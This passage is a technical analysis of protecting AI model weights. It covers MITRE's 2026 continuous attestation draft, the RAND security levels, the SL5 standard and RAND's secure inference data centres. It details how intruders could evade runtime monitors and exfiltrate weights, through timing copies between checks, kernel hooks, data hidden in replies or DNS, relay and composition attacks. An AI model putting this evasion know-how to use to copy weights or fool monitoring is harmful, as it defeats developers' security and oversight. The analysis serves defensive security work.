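A provider is in a much weaker position when its weights run on a customer's premises, because the customer controls the building, the server and the host's kernel, and has as much time as it wants. The equipment for an attack costs less than $1,000, a trivial amount compared with the cost of training a large model. An ownership certificate would only confirm that the machine belongs to the customer, who is the party that might steal the weights. A list of approved processors would still prevent outsiders from using keys stolen elsewhere,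 but the customer could extract a key from one of the approved machines.

The attack still takes skill, and a customer with a reputation to lose may never try it. For that customer, memory encryption and attestation block easy attacks, such as a memory dump by a curious administrator, and the provider has to rely on the contract to address other attacks. A provider unwilling to accept the risk of a determined customer also needs physical control of the servers, for example by placing them in a data centre run by a company that both sides trust.

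An ordinary server with unencrypted memory is more vulnerable to the same intruder. Anyone who can tap its memory modules can read the page cache and the disk key directly, without needing repeated ciphertext or a dictionary. The server's one advantage is that a separate TPM chip keeps its signing key out of main memory, so tapping the modules doesn't reveal it. The node's quotes remain accurate even while the intruder copies the weights.

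## Attestation repeated while the node runs: MITRE's 2026 draft

In the container example, an operator who requested a boot quote every minute between Monday and Thursday would have received more than 4,600 clean quotes and still missed the escape. To detect the escape, the operator has to measure the system while it runs.

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for repeating attestation while a node runs. Six of the twelve authors work at MITRE, a not-for-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. The others work at two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. The draft is version 0.9.6, dated May 2026, and MITRE (2026) released it for public review on 16 July.

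Fr0ntierX and Invary both sell related products. Fr0ntierX's experience with its Polaris platform informed key sections of the draft, according to Business Wire's *MITRE, Fr0ntierX and Invary Release the Public Review Draft of the Framework*. Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* advertises the company's software as an implementation of the draft's runtime layer.

Spina and colleagues call current cloud attestation "overwhelmingly static" because it checks a workload at boot and assumes that the initial state persists (the lasting-state assumption from the first section). A workload that passes can later load unauthorised code, be infected with a rootkit (malware that hides in the kernel) or start sending data out.

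The design is for confidential virtual machines and other TEEs, where the hardware already keeps the host out of their memory. The new checks are meant to detect an intruder inside the guest. In the earlier calculation, 100 nodes had such an intruder, and the isolation didn't help on them.

### Three layers of evidence

A program in the guest gathers measurements. A second program, the appraiser, compares them with reference values and produces a verdict. A publisher then sends the signed verdict to the organisation that relies on it. The raw measurements stay inside the TEE because they can reveal private data and because a check of kernel memory may cover gigabytes.

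| Layer | What it checks | Main evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the TEE is genuine and its firmware approved | Signed hardware report, boot measurements, firmware versions, debug setting | Mainly at boot |
| Image | Whether the guest loaded the intended software | Hashes and signatures of container images, file hashes from boot, list of software components | At boot and when containers start or change |
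| Runtime | Whether the kernel and programs still behave as expected | Hashes of kernel tables, loaded modules, program starts, outgoing connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

The runtime layer has two parts. In the kernel, it hashes the system call table, which lists the addresses the kernel jumps to when a program calls it for an operation such as opening a file. A rootkit can replace one of those addresses with the address of its own code, which changes the hash. The layer also hashes a similar table for hardware interrupts and compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list. More thorough implementations also examine the structures in kernel memory.

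The runtime layer checks applications using Linux's file measurements and eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. These record each program start and outgoing connection, and the appraiser compares these records with lists of expected behaviour. They can also record how often each program makes each kind of system call.

In the image layer, the platform vendor's reference values for the kernel and the monitoring software override the customer's. Someone with a stolen administrator login therefore can't approve a modified kernel. Keylime's users have to guard against such approvals themselves.

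Each layer returns PASS or FAIL, and the runtime layer can also return ALERT. The rule for combining them amounts to taking the worst result:

```
PASS = 0, ALERT = 1, FAIL = 2
overall verdict = highest value among the active layers
```

Each GPU gets a separate platform verdict, so one failing GPU out of eight fails the whole machine. An ALERT leaves the machine's access to keys in place, so operators can learn what normal behaviour looks like before they enforce the rules.

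The "active layers" depend on which of the draft's three levels of deployment an operator uses. One uses only the platform layer, another adds the image layer, and only the "Full" profile includes runtime checks. An operator could therefore follow the draft and publish a PASS without any evidence about the running system. The draft requires operators to disclose which layers are active, so a relying party can tell whether a PASS includes runtime checks.

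### A node that fails only the runtime check

Suppose a confidential virtual machine holding the example model passes all its checks on Thursday at 14:00:00, and the next check is at 14:01:00. At 14:00:10, a crafted request exploits a bug in the inference server and makes it start a shell, a program that runs typed commands.

| Layer | Evidence at 14:01:00 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Same processor, firmware and debug setting | PASS |
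| Image | Same container hashes and signatures | PASS |
| Runtime, kernel | Same system call table and modules | PASS |
| Runtime, applications | The inference server started a shell | FAIL |
| Overall | | FAIL |

If the shell is part of the approved image, as it may be, its hash will be on the list and file measurement alone would not flag it. The record of program starts still reveals that the shell ran, which is suspicious because the inference server does not need to run a shell.

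After a FAIL, the relying party revokes the guest's keys, and Spina and colleagues write that the workload "effectively becomes inert". This overstates the effect on a model already loaded into GPU memory, so the operator also has to shut the guest down or block its traffic. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed guest instead of repairing it, and the replacement has to pass every check before it receives keys.

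An intruder's presence may alter runtime evidence, so this evidence can change the odds in a way that a boot quote can't. In the first section's calculation, 9,900 nodes had clean quotes, and 400 of them had an intruder in memory. If runtime checks exposed half of those intruders and raised no false alarms, 9,700 nodes would pass and 200 of them would still have an intruder. The share of passing nodes with an intruder would fall from 4.04 to about 2.06 per cent. Intruders might already have stolen the weights from some of the nodes caught this way.

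### Checking the weights as they are decrypted

The image layer covers the model's weights, but the draft doesn't have the guest hash them at boot the way it hashes programs. Spina and colleagues say that weight files can exceed 100 GB and that hashing them would delay startup unacceptably. At 2 GB per second, a processor core would take five minutes to hash the example model's 600 GB.

They use authenticated encryption instead, which attaches a tag to the encrypted data. The tag is calculated from the data and the secret key. In a toy version, the encrypted file consists of two numbers, 4 and 9, and the key is 7. The tag is the remainder after dividing 7 × 4 + 7² × 9 by 97:

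```
original file:               28 + 441 = 469  ->  tag 81
altered file (9 becomes 8):  28 + 392 = 420  ->  tag 32
stolen copy:                 28 + 441 = 469  ->  tag 81
```

The guest recalculates the tag as it decrypts the file and rejects the file if the result differs from the stored tag. The guest has to read and decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little time. Real systems calculate the tag with a much stronger rule, such as the one in AES-256-GCM, the encryption method the draft names.

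Spina and colleagues say this gives the same assurance of integrity as a hash. That holds only against an attacker without the key, because anyone who has the key can alter the weights and calculate a matching tag. The draft also includes the model publisher's signature over a list of the model's files, which someone who stole the key couldn't forge. But linking that signature securely to the weights would normally require hashing the whole file, which would bring back the delay.

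The last line of the toy example shows why a valid tag isn't evidence that the weights have stayed confidential. Copying a file doesn't change it, so the original passes the check however many copies exist. The check also happens only during decryption, so it doesn't cover the weeks that the weights then spend in GPU memory, when somebody could read or alter them.

MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a companion to the draft, treats confidentiality as a separate goal. It relies on hardware isolation to keep the host out of memory and on a filter on outgoing connections to stop a compromised guest from sending secrets out.

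### A 12-second copy and a 60-second interval

Whether a periodic check can interrupt a theft depends on how fast the weights can leave. The example model is 600 GB, or 4,800 gigabits. Ignoring overhead, a full copy takes:

```
at 400 Gb/s:  4,800 / 400 =     12 seconds
at  10 Gb/s:  4,800 / 10  =    480 seconds  (8 minutes)
at 100 Mb/s:  4,800 / 0.1 = 48,000 seconds  (13.3 hours)
```

Checks run every 60 seconds by default, so an intruder who starts copying the weights just after one has 60 seconds until the next. If a machine stops reporting, the draft has the publisher declare a FAIL after a set window. Spina and colleagues recommend a window of twice the check interval, which is 120 seconds by default.

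| Speed | Full copy | Copied in 60 seconds | Copied in 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 12 seconds | The whole model | The whole model |
| 10 Gb/s | 8 minutes | 75 GB (12.5%) | 150 GB (25%) |
| 100 Mb/s | 13.3 hours | 0.75 GB (0.125%) | 1.5 GB (0.25%) |

At 400 Gb/s, the copy can begin and end between two checks. If the intruder starts at a random moment, a check has a one-in-five chance of falling within the 12 seconds the copy takes. Even then, the appraiser has to reach a verdict and the operator has to cut the connection before the copy finishes. An intruder who can see when the checks run can start right after one and finish before the next.

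At 80 Gb/s, a full copy takes 60 seconds. At any slower speed, at least one check happens during the copy. If the verdict and the response take another 10 seconds, the operator can count on stopping the copy only at speeds below about 69 Gb/s.

The operator can shorten the interval between reports. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which Keylime detected policy violations in file measurements in under one second. If an operator could detect and block a theft within one second, an intruder copying data at 400 Gb/s would get 50 GB, a twelfth of the model. But that test didn't include the draft's deeper checks of kernel memory, which take more work. The draft also leaves operators to work out the overhead of frequent reports from many GPUs.

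These times assume that the copy is the first suspicious event. An intruder who explores the guest for ten minutes before copying anything will go through about ten checks in that time. A prepared script could break in and start copying within seconds, especially if the attacker has practised on the same software.

The filter for outgoing connections doesn't depend on the interval. If it blocks a connection to an address that isn't on the approved list, the copy never starts. But the filter runs in the guest's kernel, so an intruder who controls that kernel can switch it off. A bandwidth cap enforced outside the node would still hold, and could lengthen a 12-second copy to hours.

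The interval can also limit how long stolen passwords and access tokens keep working. Spina and colleagues suggest giving services credentials that expire after at most two or three intervals, and renewing them only while the machine passes attestation. A thief could then use a stolen credential for up to three minutes, instead of until somebody notices and replaces it.

### Silencing or corrupting the checks

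If an intruder blocks the reports, the publisher declares a FAIL two minutes after the last one arrived. At 400 Gb/s, that is enough time to send the model ten times over. At 100 Mb/s, the intruder can send only 1/400 of the model in that time, so an intruder limited to that speed needs the reports to continue and to look normal.

The draft makes it hard to replay old reports. Each report carries a signature and a number that must be higher than the last, and a relying party can send a random number and ask for a fresh response to it. These measures protect a verdict after the appraiser has signed it, but they don't help if an intruder gives the appraiser false measurements.

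Rowe, who later co-wrote the draft, analysed this problem mathematically in *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016). He starts from the premise that measurement can at best detect corruption, not prevent it. His "recent or deep" theorem applies to systems that measure their deeper components first, such as the kernel before the programs that run on it. To corrupt a component of such a system undetected, an attacker must either use the short time between measurements to corrupt something that component depends on, or corrupt something deeper.

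The order of the checks matters because an attacker can also undo a corruption. In Rowe's example, a virus checker scans a machine, and another program checks the virus checker. If the scan comes first, the attacker can corrupt the virus checker days in advance, let it report a clean scan, and restore it just before the other program checks it. If the other program runs first, the attacker has to corrupt the virus checker between that check and the scan, which is much harder.

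Rowe's theorem shows only that an attacker has to act quickly, so a recent attack could still succeed. With 60 seconds between attestations, an attacker would have time for a theft that takes 12 seconds.

A sophisticated attack on this design would target the guest's kernel or the appraiser. The draft allows the appraiser to run as a container in the same guest, where an intruder who controls the kernel could interfere with it. It also allows the appraiser to run at a higher privilege level inside the TEE, out of the guest kernel's reach, which is safer for valuable weights. An intruder who controls the kernel could also interfere with the file measurements. *PDRIMA* (2025), a paper on runtime measurement, notes that even improved versions of Linux's measurement system depend on a correct kernel and so inherit its attack surface.

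### Attacks that raise no alarm

Spina and colleagues list several gaps in their design. One is that the basic kernel checks cover the system call table, the interrupt table and the list of modules, but not other ways to redirect kernel functions. Developers use the Linux features kprobes and ftrace to attach code to a kernel function while the system runs. An intruder with enough privilege can use them too, without changing the hashes. Spina and colleagues advise implementers to list all active hooks and compare them with the expected ones, or to disclose that they don't.

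Python code is harder to measure than compiled programs. Many inference servers use Python and may load or generate code as they run, which file measurement can miss. The draft relies on behavioural monitoring to cover these cases.

But behavioural monitoring only detects departures from the expected profile. The inference server is supposed to read the weights and send replies to users, so an intruder who takes it over without starting a new program can hide pieces of the weights in those replies. This took 17 days in the earlier example, and the node would pass about 25,000 checks in that time.

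Repeating a check makes detection more likely only if each repetition adds a new chance of detecting the theft. Copying the weights at 100 Mb/s takes long enough for 800 checks. If each check had an independent 1 per cent chance of detecting the copying, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99.9 per cent. If the method can't detect that kind of theft, all 800 checks will miss it.

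Data can also leave through connections the filter permits. Spina and colleagues mention hiding data in ordinary API traffic, in the timing of messages, or in DNS queries (the requests computers send to look up internet addresses). The draft makes monitoring the content of DNS queries optional. Sending 600 GB through DNS would take billions of queries, which would be hard for an operator to miss. But the 64-byte disk key fits in one query, so none of the transfer times above apply to it.

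The design in the draft doesn't prevent the initial break-in. Spina and colleagues write that it doesn't make unsafe code safe, and that an attack might change only a program's data, such as the setting that marks a user as an administrator. The program then does what its code allows, so the sensors report nothing unusual.

The draft is weakest on GPU memory, where the weights are held most of the time. Evidence of unusual GPU behaviour, such as unexpected memory reads, depends on what GPU makers choose to report. No standard for this reporting exists yet, and the draft lists it as future work. The draft also leaves defence against physical attacks to the cloud provider and assumes that the chipmakers' signing keys are safe, although the TEE.fail researchers extracted one.

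Another weakness is in how attestation is tied to encrypted connections. The draft requires a machine's attestation evidence to include a commitment to the key that secures the connection, so that a client knows it is talking to the attested machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research on protocols of this kind, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's evidence while the client sent its data to a compromised one. They didn't test the MITRE draft, which acknowledges relay attacks on some methods and requires implementers to disclose which method they use. A key service that relied on a vulnerable method could send the model key to a compromised machine.

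### No independent test so far

MITRE took comments on its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* until 31 August 2026 and has promised a revision that takes them into account. As of early October, MITRE doesn't appear to have published a later version or the comments, and there appears to be no independent test of the framework. The threat model states that nobody has carried out a formal threat assessment, testing or validation against the threat catalogues it draws on. The open-source software that could be used for such tests is still only planned.

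The main public commentary on the draft is *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* (2026) by Rogers, who is Invary's chief executive and one of the draft's authors. Rogers argues that runtime attestation covers the period between a flaw's disclosure and its patch, because it verifies whether a system is still trustworthy "regardless of patch status". Runtime attestation would help in that period against attackers who install a rootkit or start unexpected programs. The draft's own list of limits rules out Rogers's broader claim, because an attacker can exploit an unpatched flaw and stay within the expected behaviour.

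The closest available evidence comes from Keylime, which can also check file measurements repeatedly while a node runs. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes an earlier study of this use of Keylime, in which researchers found five weaknesses that let attackers evade detection. They also found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. They reduced these problems by generating the policy automatically as the software changed.

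False alarms would be disruptive under the MITRE draft because a FAIL leads to immediate revocation and usually a new guest. A fleet of 10,000 nodes, each checked every minute, undergoes 14.4 million checks a day. If one in 100,000 failed by mistake, the operator would have to replace 144 healthy guests every day and load 600 GB of weights into each. To avoid this, an operator might leave the behavioural checks in ALERT mode, where a node keeps its keys even after the inference server starts a shell.

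## Boot attestation in the RAND security levels and the SL5 standard

MITRE's draft relies on detecting an intruder while the node runs. Security frameworks for model weights also plan for an intruder who goes undetected, mainly by limiting how much data can leave.

The terms these frameworks share come from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes about 38 ways to steal weights and defines five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of them from frontier AI companies.

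| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten experts, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
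| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. RAND writes that systems at the first four levels will "likely" stop their class of attacker, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations in the last row. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for comparing security spending with protection, and says nobody should use them as a standard.

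### A TPM at SL1 and hash comparisons at SL3

At SL1, the RAND level meant to stop an amateur with $1,000, all devices with sensitive access need a modern design that establishes a root of trust. RAND's example is the TPM, the chip behind boot attestation. The requirement doesn't include checking the TPM's quotes, so a server could meet it with a TPM that records every boot even if no verifier ever reads the record.

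RAND's detailed list of measures doesn't name attestation at any level, but operators could use attestation to carry out two of the measures. At SL4, every device has to be verified automatically before it joins the network. At SL3, the operator keeps a "gold image", a read-only, hashed copy of all software that matters for the security of the weights, and frequently compares the software in use with it. The gold image serves the same purpose as a verifier's reference values. Boot registers usually miss software that starts after the kernel, such as NVIDIA's container toolkit, but the gold image can cover it.

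Two other SL3 measures are relevant to the container escape described earlier. Machines that store weights may not share their hardware with less secure applications or with other organisations' jobs. The example node broke this rule by running a tampered image next to the inference server. Production systems must also install critical security updates within seven days. This deadline helps only once an update exists, and NVIDIA took weeks to publish its bulletins on the first two toolkit flaws.

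### Interfaces that make copying difficult

At SL3, RAND also wants authorised people to use the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and it suggests three kinds of interface.

- *Reviewed functions*: users can call only functions that the security team has judged hard to abuse. For ordinary inference, text goes in and text comes out.
- *Limited output*: users can run any code they like on a secure server, but the total output stays below a small share of the weights, such as 1 per cent a year.
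- *An isolated room*: users can do anything with the weights on machines that have no network connection, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

Reviewing functions is hard because a function can look harmless and still leak the weights. If a function returns the single weight at a given position, a program can call it for every position and copy the whole model. A function that lets an engineer choose how to score the model's output can leak the weights in a similar way. According to RAND, many popular tools for debugging and studying models fail all three tests because they give users full access to the weights.

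RAND gives 400 KB per hour as an example output rate for the limited-output server. It equates this with about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB per hour is about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, per second. At that rate, 600 GB would take 171 years to leave the server.

At SL3, the output limit covers only some of the ways to reach the weights, and RAND doesn't require hardware to enforce it. If a program on the server enforces the limit, an intruder with root access can switch it off.

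### Confidential computing and a hardware limit at SL4

At SL4, the limit has to be in the hardware and apply to every continuous connection between the protected setup and the outside world. The protected setup can be one server or a whole data centre. RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth and capping the total data transferred per year at perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights, though it says setting the threshold accurately needs more research. For the example model, 5 per cent is 30 GB a year, so a full copy would take 20 years.

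RAND adds confidential computing "when available". In 2024 it thought the GPU versions might not be ready for production, but it included them because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that they were important. It sets three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- A key generated inside the TEE encrypts the weights, and the key never leaves the TEE.
- The TEE runs only audited, signed code chosen in advance, and that code outputs nothing except the model's response.

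NVIDIA's reference design for self-hosted models falls short of the first two. It does not cover physical attacks, and the provider creates the model key outside the TEE, then has a key service send it in. RAND's amateur attacker could now afford the equipment for a physical attack like TEE.fail, but would lack the skill and the access to the server.

RAND doesn't explain how an outsider would check that a TEE meets these conditions. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, describes RAND's directions on confidential computing as brief and presents its design paper with Anthropic as going further. That paper uses attestation for the check RAND doesn't explain. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

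Two more SL4 measures support the output limit. Specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code handles every connection to the outside and accepts only simple requests, such as an inference request. The operator also places a test program inside the protected setup. The program keeps trying to copy itself and contact an internet address, so it would reveal a forgotten connection that no boot measurement covers.

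The limit is hard to meet while running a busy public service. Suppose the example node sends its users 2,500 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about 4 bytes each. That is 10 KB per second, or about 315 GB a year, more than ten times what the 5 per cent limit allows. A developer that serves millions of people from such nodes would need a much looser limit, which would leave more room to hide weights in replies.

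### Two ways to store weights at SL5

RAND lets SL5 organisations choose between two forms of storage, and expects them to use one for training and the other for serving the finished model.

For training and some research, the weights stay in a completely isolated network. Anything that leaves, including a paper document, needs approval from several people. The storage devices that carry data out can hold at most a hundredth of the model, or 6 GB in the example. Across all forms of communication, no more than 50 GB may leave per month.

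For serving the model, RAND proposes a hardware security module built for machine learning. The device would store the weights instead of keys, support inference and fine-tuning, and have no function that outputs the weights. The hardware would enforce this restriction, so an attacker could not bypass it by getting malicious code signed. RAND considers this design far more robust than its other proposals, but in 2024 it knew of no such device and left many questions open, such as how several devices would exchange weights during training.

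### Weight enclaves in the SL5 standard

RAND's benchmarks have since led to work on standards. An agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, for a July workshop on AI data centre security lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another by Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for SL5.

Her group, the SL5 Task Force, belongs to the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The group writes on its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at frontier AI organisations doesn't reach SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what is needed to reach it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. This preliminary draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and covers only what organisations have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It is meant to let a developer reach SL5 by 2028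 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

The standard is mainly for a developer whose models do much of its AI research. Such a developer gets less of its value from serving customers, so it can accept a network that is cut off from the outside world. That network contains smaller networks called Weight Enclaves. Every system that needs direct access to the weights, whether for training, inference or research on the model's inner workings, runs in an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly.

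Enclaves follow an allow-by-exception rule that blocks every program that isn't on an approved list. Developers have to test and sign all code before it enters, and they can't write or run code interactively inside. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run elsewhere in the isolated network, on confined machines without access to the weights.

The signing rule also applies to the accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that run the model), which must check a signature on everything they execute, down to the small programs that carry out individual calculations. Like a known-good hash, a signature doesn't rule out flaws in the code. But the rule would keep a customer's container image, or a copying tool written by an intruder, out of an enclave.

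### Accelerators that don't trust the host

Thiergart and colleagues name attestation and apply it to the accelerator. The chip signs its boot measurements with a key that its hardware protects. Before sending the chip sensitive data, the sender checks the signature and the firmware version, without having to trust the server that hosts it. Accelerators also have to authenticate one another before they exchange data. The standard leaves boot checks for the server's other parts to existing government frameworks.

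The draft also requires "continuous attestation verification" with logs that reveal tampering. It devotes only one sentence to this requirement and doesn't specify an interval, so it's unclear whether checking every minute would be enough.

The chip's isolation has to keep working after the attestation. On the example node, the main processor decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs. Under the standard, the encrypted weights travel through the server unopened, and only the accelerator decrypts them. The sequence is:

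1. The accelerator shuts the host out of part of its memory.
2. It decrypts the weights there, with a key from its own protected store.
3. It runs the model.
4. It encrypts the results, and only then lets the host read them.

The host can't override this, even with root access. The page cache would hold only ciphertext, and the disk key would never be in kernel memory. Links between accelerators are encrypted too, and the chips need protection against tampering wherever they hold readable data.

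Buyers have to test some of this themselves. Before accepting a delivery, they check a sample of the chips to confirm that the host can't read the protected memory, that the attestation is valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A quote can show that a feature is switched on but not that it works, so these tests give an operator evidence that a quote can't.

### Accelerators that don't exist yet

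Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips don't meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor's TEE for memory isolation and code checking instead of controlling them directly, so a break in that TEE can also undermine the GPU's protection.

The draft names a further gap, which it calls a composition attack. A compromised host takes operations that are each authorised and harmless, and combines them to extract data. A model's basic operation is to multiply an input by a table of weights, which makes it possible to illustrate the problem with four numbers:

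```
weights:        row 1 = (3, 8)    row 2 = (5, 2)

input (1, 0) -> 1 × (3, 8) + 0 × (5, 2) = (3, 8)
input (0, 1) -> 0 × (3, 8) + 1 × (5, 2) = (5, 2)
```

In normal use, the result goes through many further calculations before any text comes out, so users never see the rows. But the multiplication and the step that returns a result to the host are both approved programs. If the host can call them in any order, it can feed in (1, 0), request the result immediately and receive the first row of weights, while every signature remains valid and the accelerator's attestation stays clean.

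Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the main processor. In the example, the firmware would not return anything straight after the first multiplication. Developers could instead merge the whole calculation into one program that never exposes its intermediate results. This avoids waiting for chipmakers but makes the developer's software more complex. The draft lists as open questions whether either remedy will work for training, inference and research, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

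### How long 600 GB takes to leave

Thiergart and colleagues intend the outbound bandwidth limit to hold when every other measure has failed. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave, even if nobody notices the theft. The cap applies only to outgoing data, so new weights and code can still enter at full speed. An intruder could also copy the model between nodes in the enclave at full speed, but the cap would still limit how fast it could leave.

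The draft leaves organisations to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, given the size of the model and the attackers they expect. Its appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. The time to move 600 GB through an SL5 enclave's boundary therefore depends on the limit each operator chooses. RAND's examples give an idea of the range.

File size is a poor basis for the choice because, as RAND points out, a thief may need much less than the whole file. Models often work well with only 4 bits per weight. If the example model stores each weight in 16 bits, a 4-bit copy takes up 150 GB. Many large models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND suggests that a quarter of the weights could provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 4-bit copy is 37.5 GB.

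| Limit | Full file, 600 GB | 4-bit copy, 150 GB | Quarter of that copy, 37.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB per hour (an SL3 example) | 171 years | 43 years | 11 years |
| 5 per cent of the file per year (an SL4 example) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 50 GB per month (the SL5 maximum for an isolated network) | 12 months | 3 months | 23 days |

The SL5 row looks the weakest because its limit covers all data that leaves, including data on approved storage devices, which an intruder can't approve alone. SL4's tighter limit on network connections still applies at SL5. RAND also had larger models in mind, and a 10 TB model would take more than 16 years to copy out at 50 GB per month.

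RAND advises organisations to assume that the useful size of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. An operator who wants any theft to take five years can then calculate the limit:

```
limit = useful size / shortest acceptable time

600 GB  / 5 years = 120 GB a year   (about 3.8 KB per second)
37.5 GB / 5 years = 7.5 GB a year   (about 240 bytes per second)
```

A limit of 240 bytes per second is too low for a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and that organisations otherwise need different controls. To reduce the output, they suggest that the enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before passing on the answer, or combine many results into one. They also suggest that a powerful model inside could send out only the outline of an experiment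 for less capable models outside to carry out.

A limit on each enclave also has to account for the other enclaves. If 20 enclaves hold the same model and each may send out 5 per cent of it a year, an attacker who has broken into all 20 can take a different 5 per cent from each and assemble the whole model within a year.

Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives, so the limit doesn't apply to them. The drives need physical protection, and two people have to authorise operations on the weights. The limit does little to protect a drive's key, because even at 400 KB per hour a 64-byte key gets out in under a second. A thief who has both the key and the drive can read the model outside the facility. This is a reason to keep such keys in hardware that software can't read, as the standard requires for the accelerators' keys.

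### RAND's design for inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, applies SL5 to the narrower task of only running finished models. The buildings it describes don't need to accommodate training or researchers who want to examine the weights.

The design divides the data centre into strictly separated parts. Some of the links between them are data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. An inward-pointing diode lets an operator load a model but gives an intruder no way to send anything back along that link. An inference service also needs an outgoing path to return answers. Formal verification covers the protocols the parts use to communicate, using mathematical proof to show that they meet their specification.

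A proof of this kind can rule out whole classes of programming error, including the parsing flaws that let an attacker take over a server with a crafted request. It covers only the properties in the specification. If the specification allows replies of up to 4 KB, a reply containing 4 KB of hidden weights may satisfy it, so a limit on total output is still useful with a verified protocol.

RAND says that such data centres can be built today with proven technologies. The SL5 standard relies on accelerators that don't exist yet, but it covers a different kind of facility. Its enclaves have to support changing research code, while RAND's data centres run fixed software with few features, few connections and little physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use. It also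 recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so nobody has yet tested the claim about proven technologies in a complete facility.

Fixed software makes a verifier's work easier, because the list of accepted hashes rarely changes. It may also leave a known flaw in place longer, so the isolation has to keep attackers from reaching it.

### A clean boot followed by a break-in

The table shows how each measure applies to two attackers, the one who gained root in the container example and one who instead exploits a flaw in the approved code that computes with the weights.

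| Measure | Where it comes from | Attacker with root on the host | Attacker in the code that uses the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM and boot record | SL1 | No protection | No protection |
| Comparison with a gold image | SL3 | May reveal changed files | Reveals nothing if no file changes |
| Restricted interface in ordinary software | SL3 | No protection | No protection |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Weights stay unreadable while the TEE holds | No protection |
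| Isolation controlled by the accelerator | SL5 standard | Weights stay unreadable unless a composition attack works | No protection |
| Hardware limit on output | SL4 and SL5 standard | Slows the theft | Slows the theft |
| Security module that stores the weights | SL5 | Weights stay inside | Weights stay inside if the hardware limits hold |
| Inward data diode | 2026 design | Nothing leaves by that link | Nothing leaves by that link |

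In the two rows on isolation, attestation only confirms that the protection is on before the owner of the weights sends a key. The output limit needs no evidence from the node because it is enforced outside the node, for instance by a slow cable, which has no software for an attacker to take over.

The limit slows a theft but doesn't prevent it, so its value depends on how long the attacker goes undetected. In 90 days, under a limit of 30 GB a year, an attacker can take 7.4 GB, about 1.2 per cent of the example file. If the node had only the TPM and the boot record, the same attacker could take the whole file in 12 seconds. RAND considers it unclear whether 1 per cent of a model's weights is of any use to a thief, though it warns that this may change.

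RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It counts a layer as independent only if it is expected to hold after all the others have failed completely. By that definition, memory encryption and a key service that relies on the processor's quote are hard to count as two layers, because an attacker who can tap the processor's memory, as in the TEE.fail attack, may defeat both. A bandwidth limit at the edge of the enclave is a separate layer, because a stolen attestation key doesn't increase the connection's bandwidth.

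## What AI developers and vendors publish about attestation and weights

RAND and the SL5 Task Force describe what organisations should do, while developers and vendors publish statements about what they already do or what their products can do. Outsiders usually have to judge these statements without access to the systems. The promises in these statements differ, and each needs different evidence.

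A *mechanism claim* is about how one component behaves. For example, NVIDIA writes in its reference design that the provider releases the key "because the workload proved it's the approved image". Anyone with the equipment can test this by altering the image and requesting the key.

An *attacker claim* is a claim that certain attackers, such as criminal groups, can't steal the weights from the system as a whole. Testing one mechanism can't settle it, because an attacker may find a way around it. Hired testers can imitate the attackers, but their failure to steal the weights is weaker evidence than it looks. If each attempt had a 14 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 20. The testers' failure is also evidence only about attackers no better than they are.

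A *no-leak claim* is a claim that no one can get the weights out. Failed attempts can't prove it, however many there are, because a single successful theft would disprove it.

### Anthropic's claim about attackers

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model the company put under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These safeguards are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protection for more dangerous models. Under the security standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

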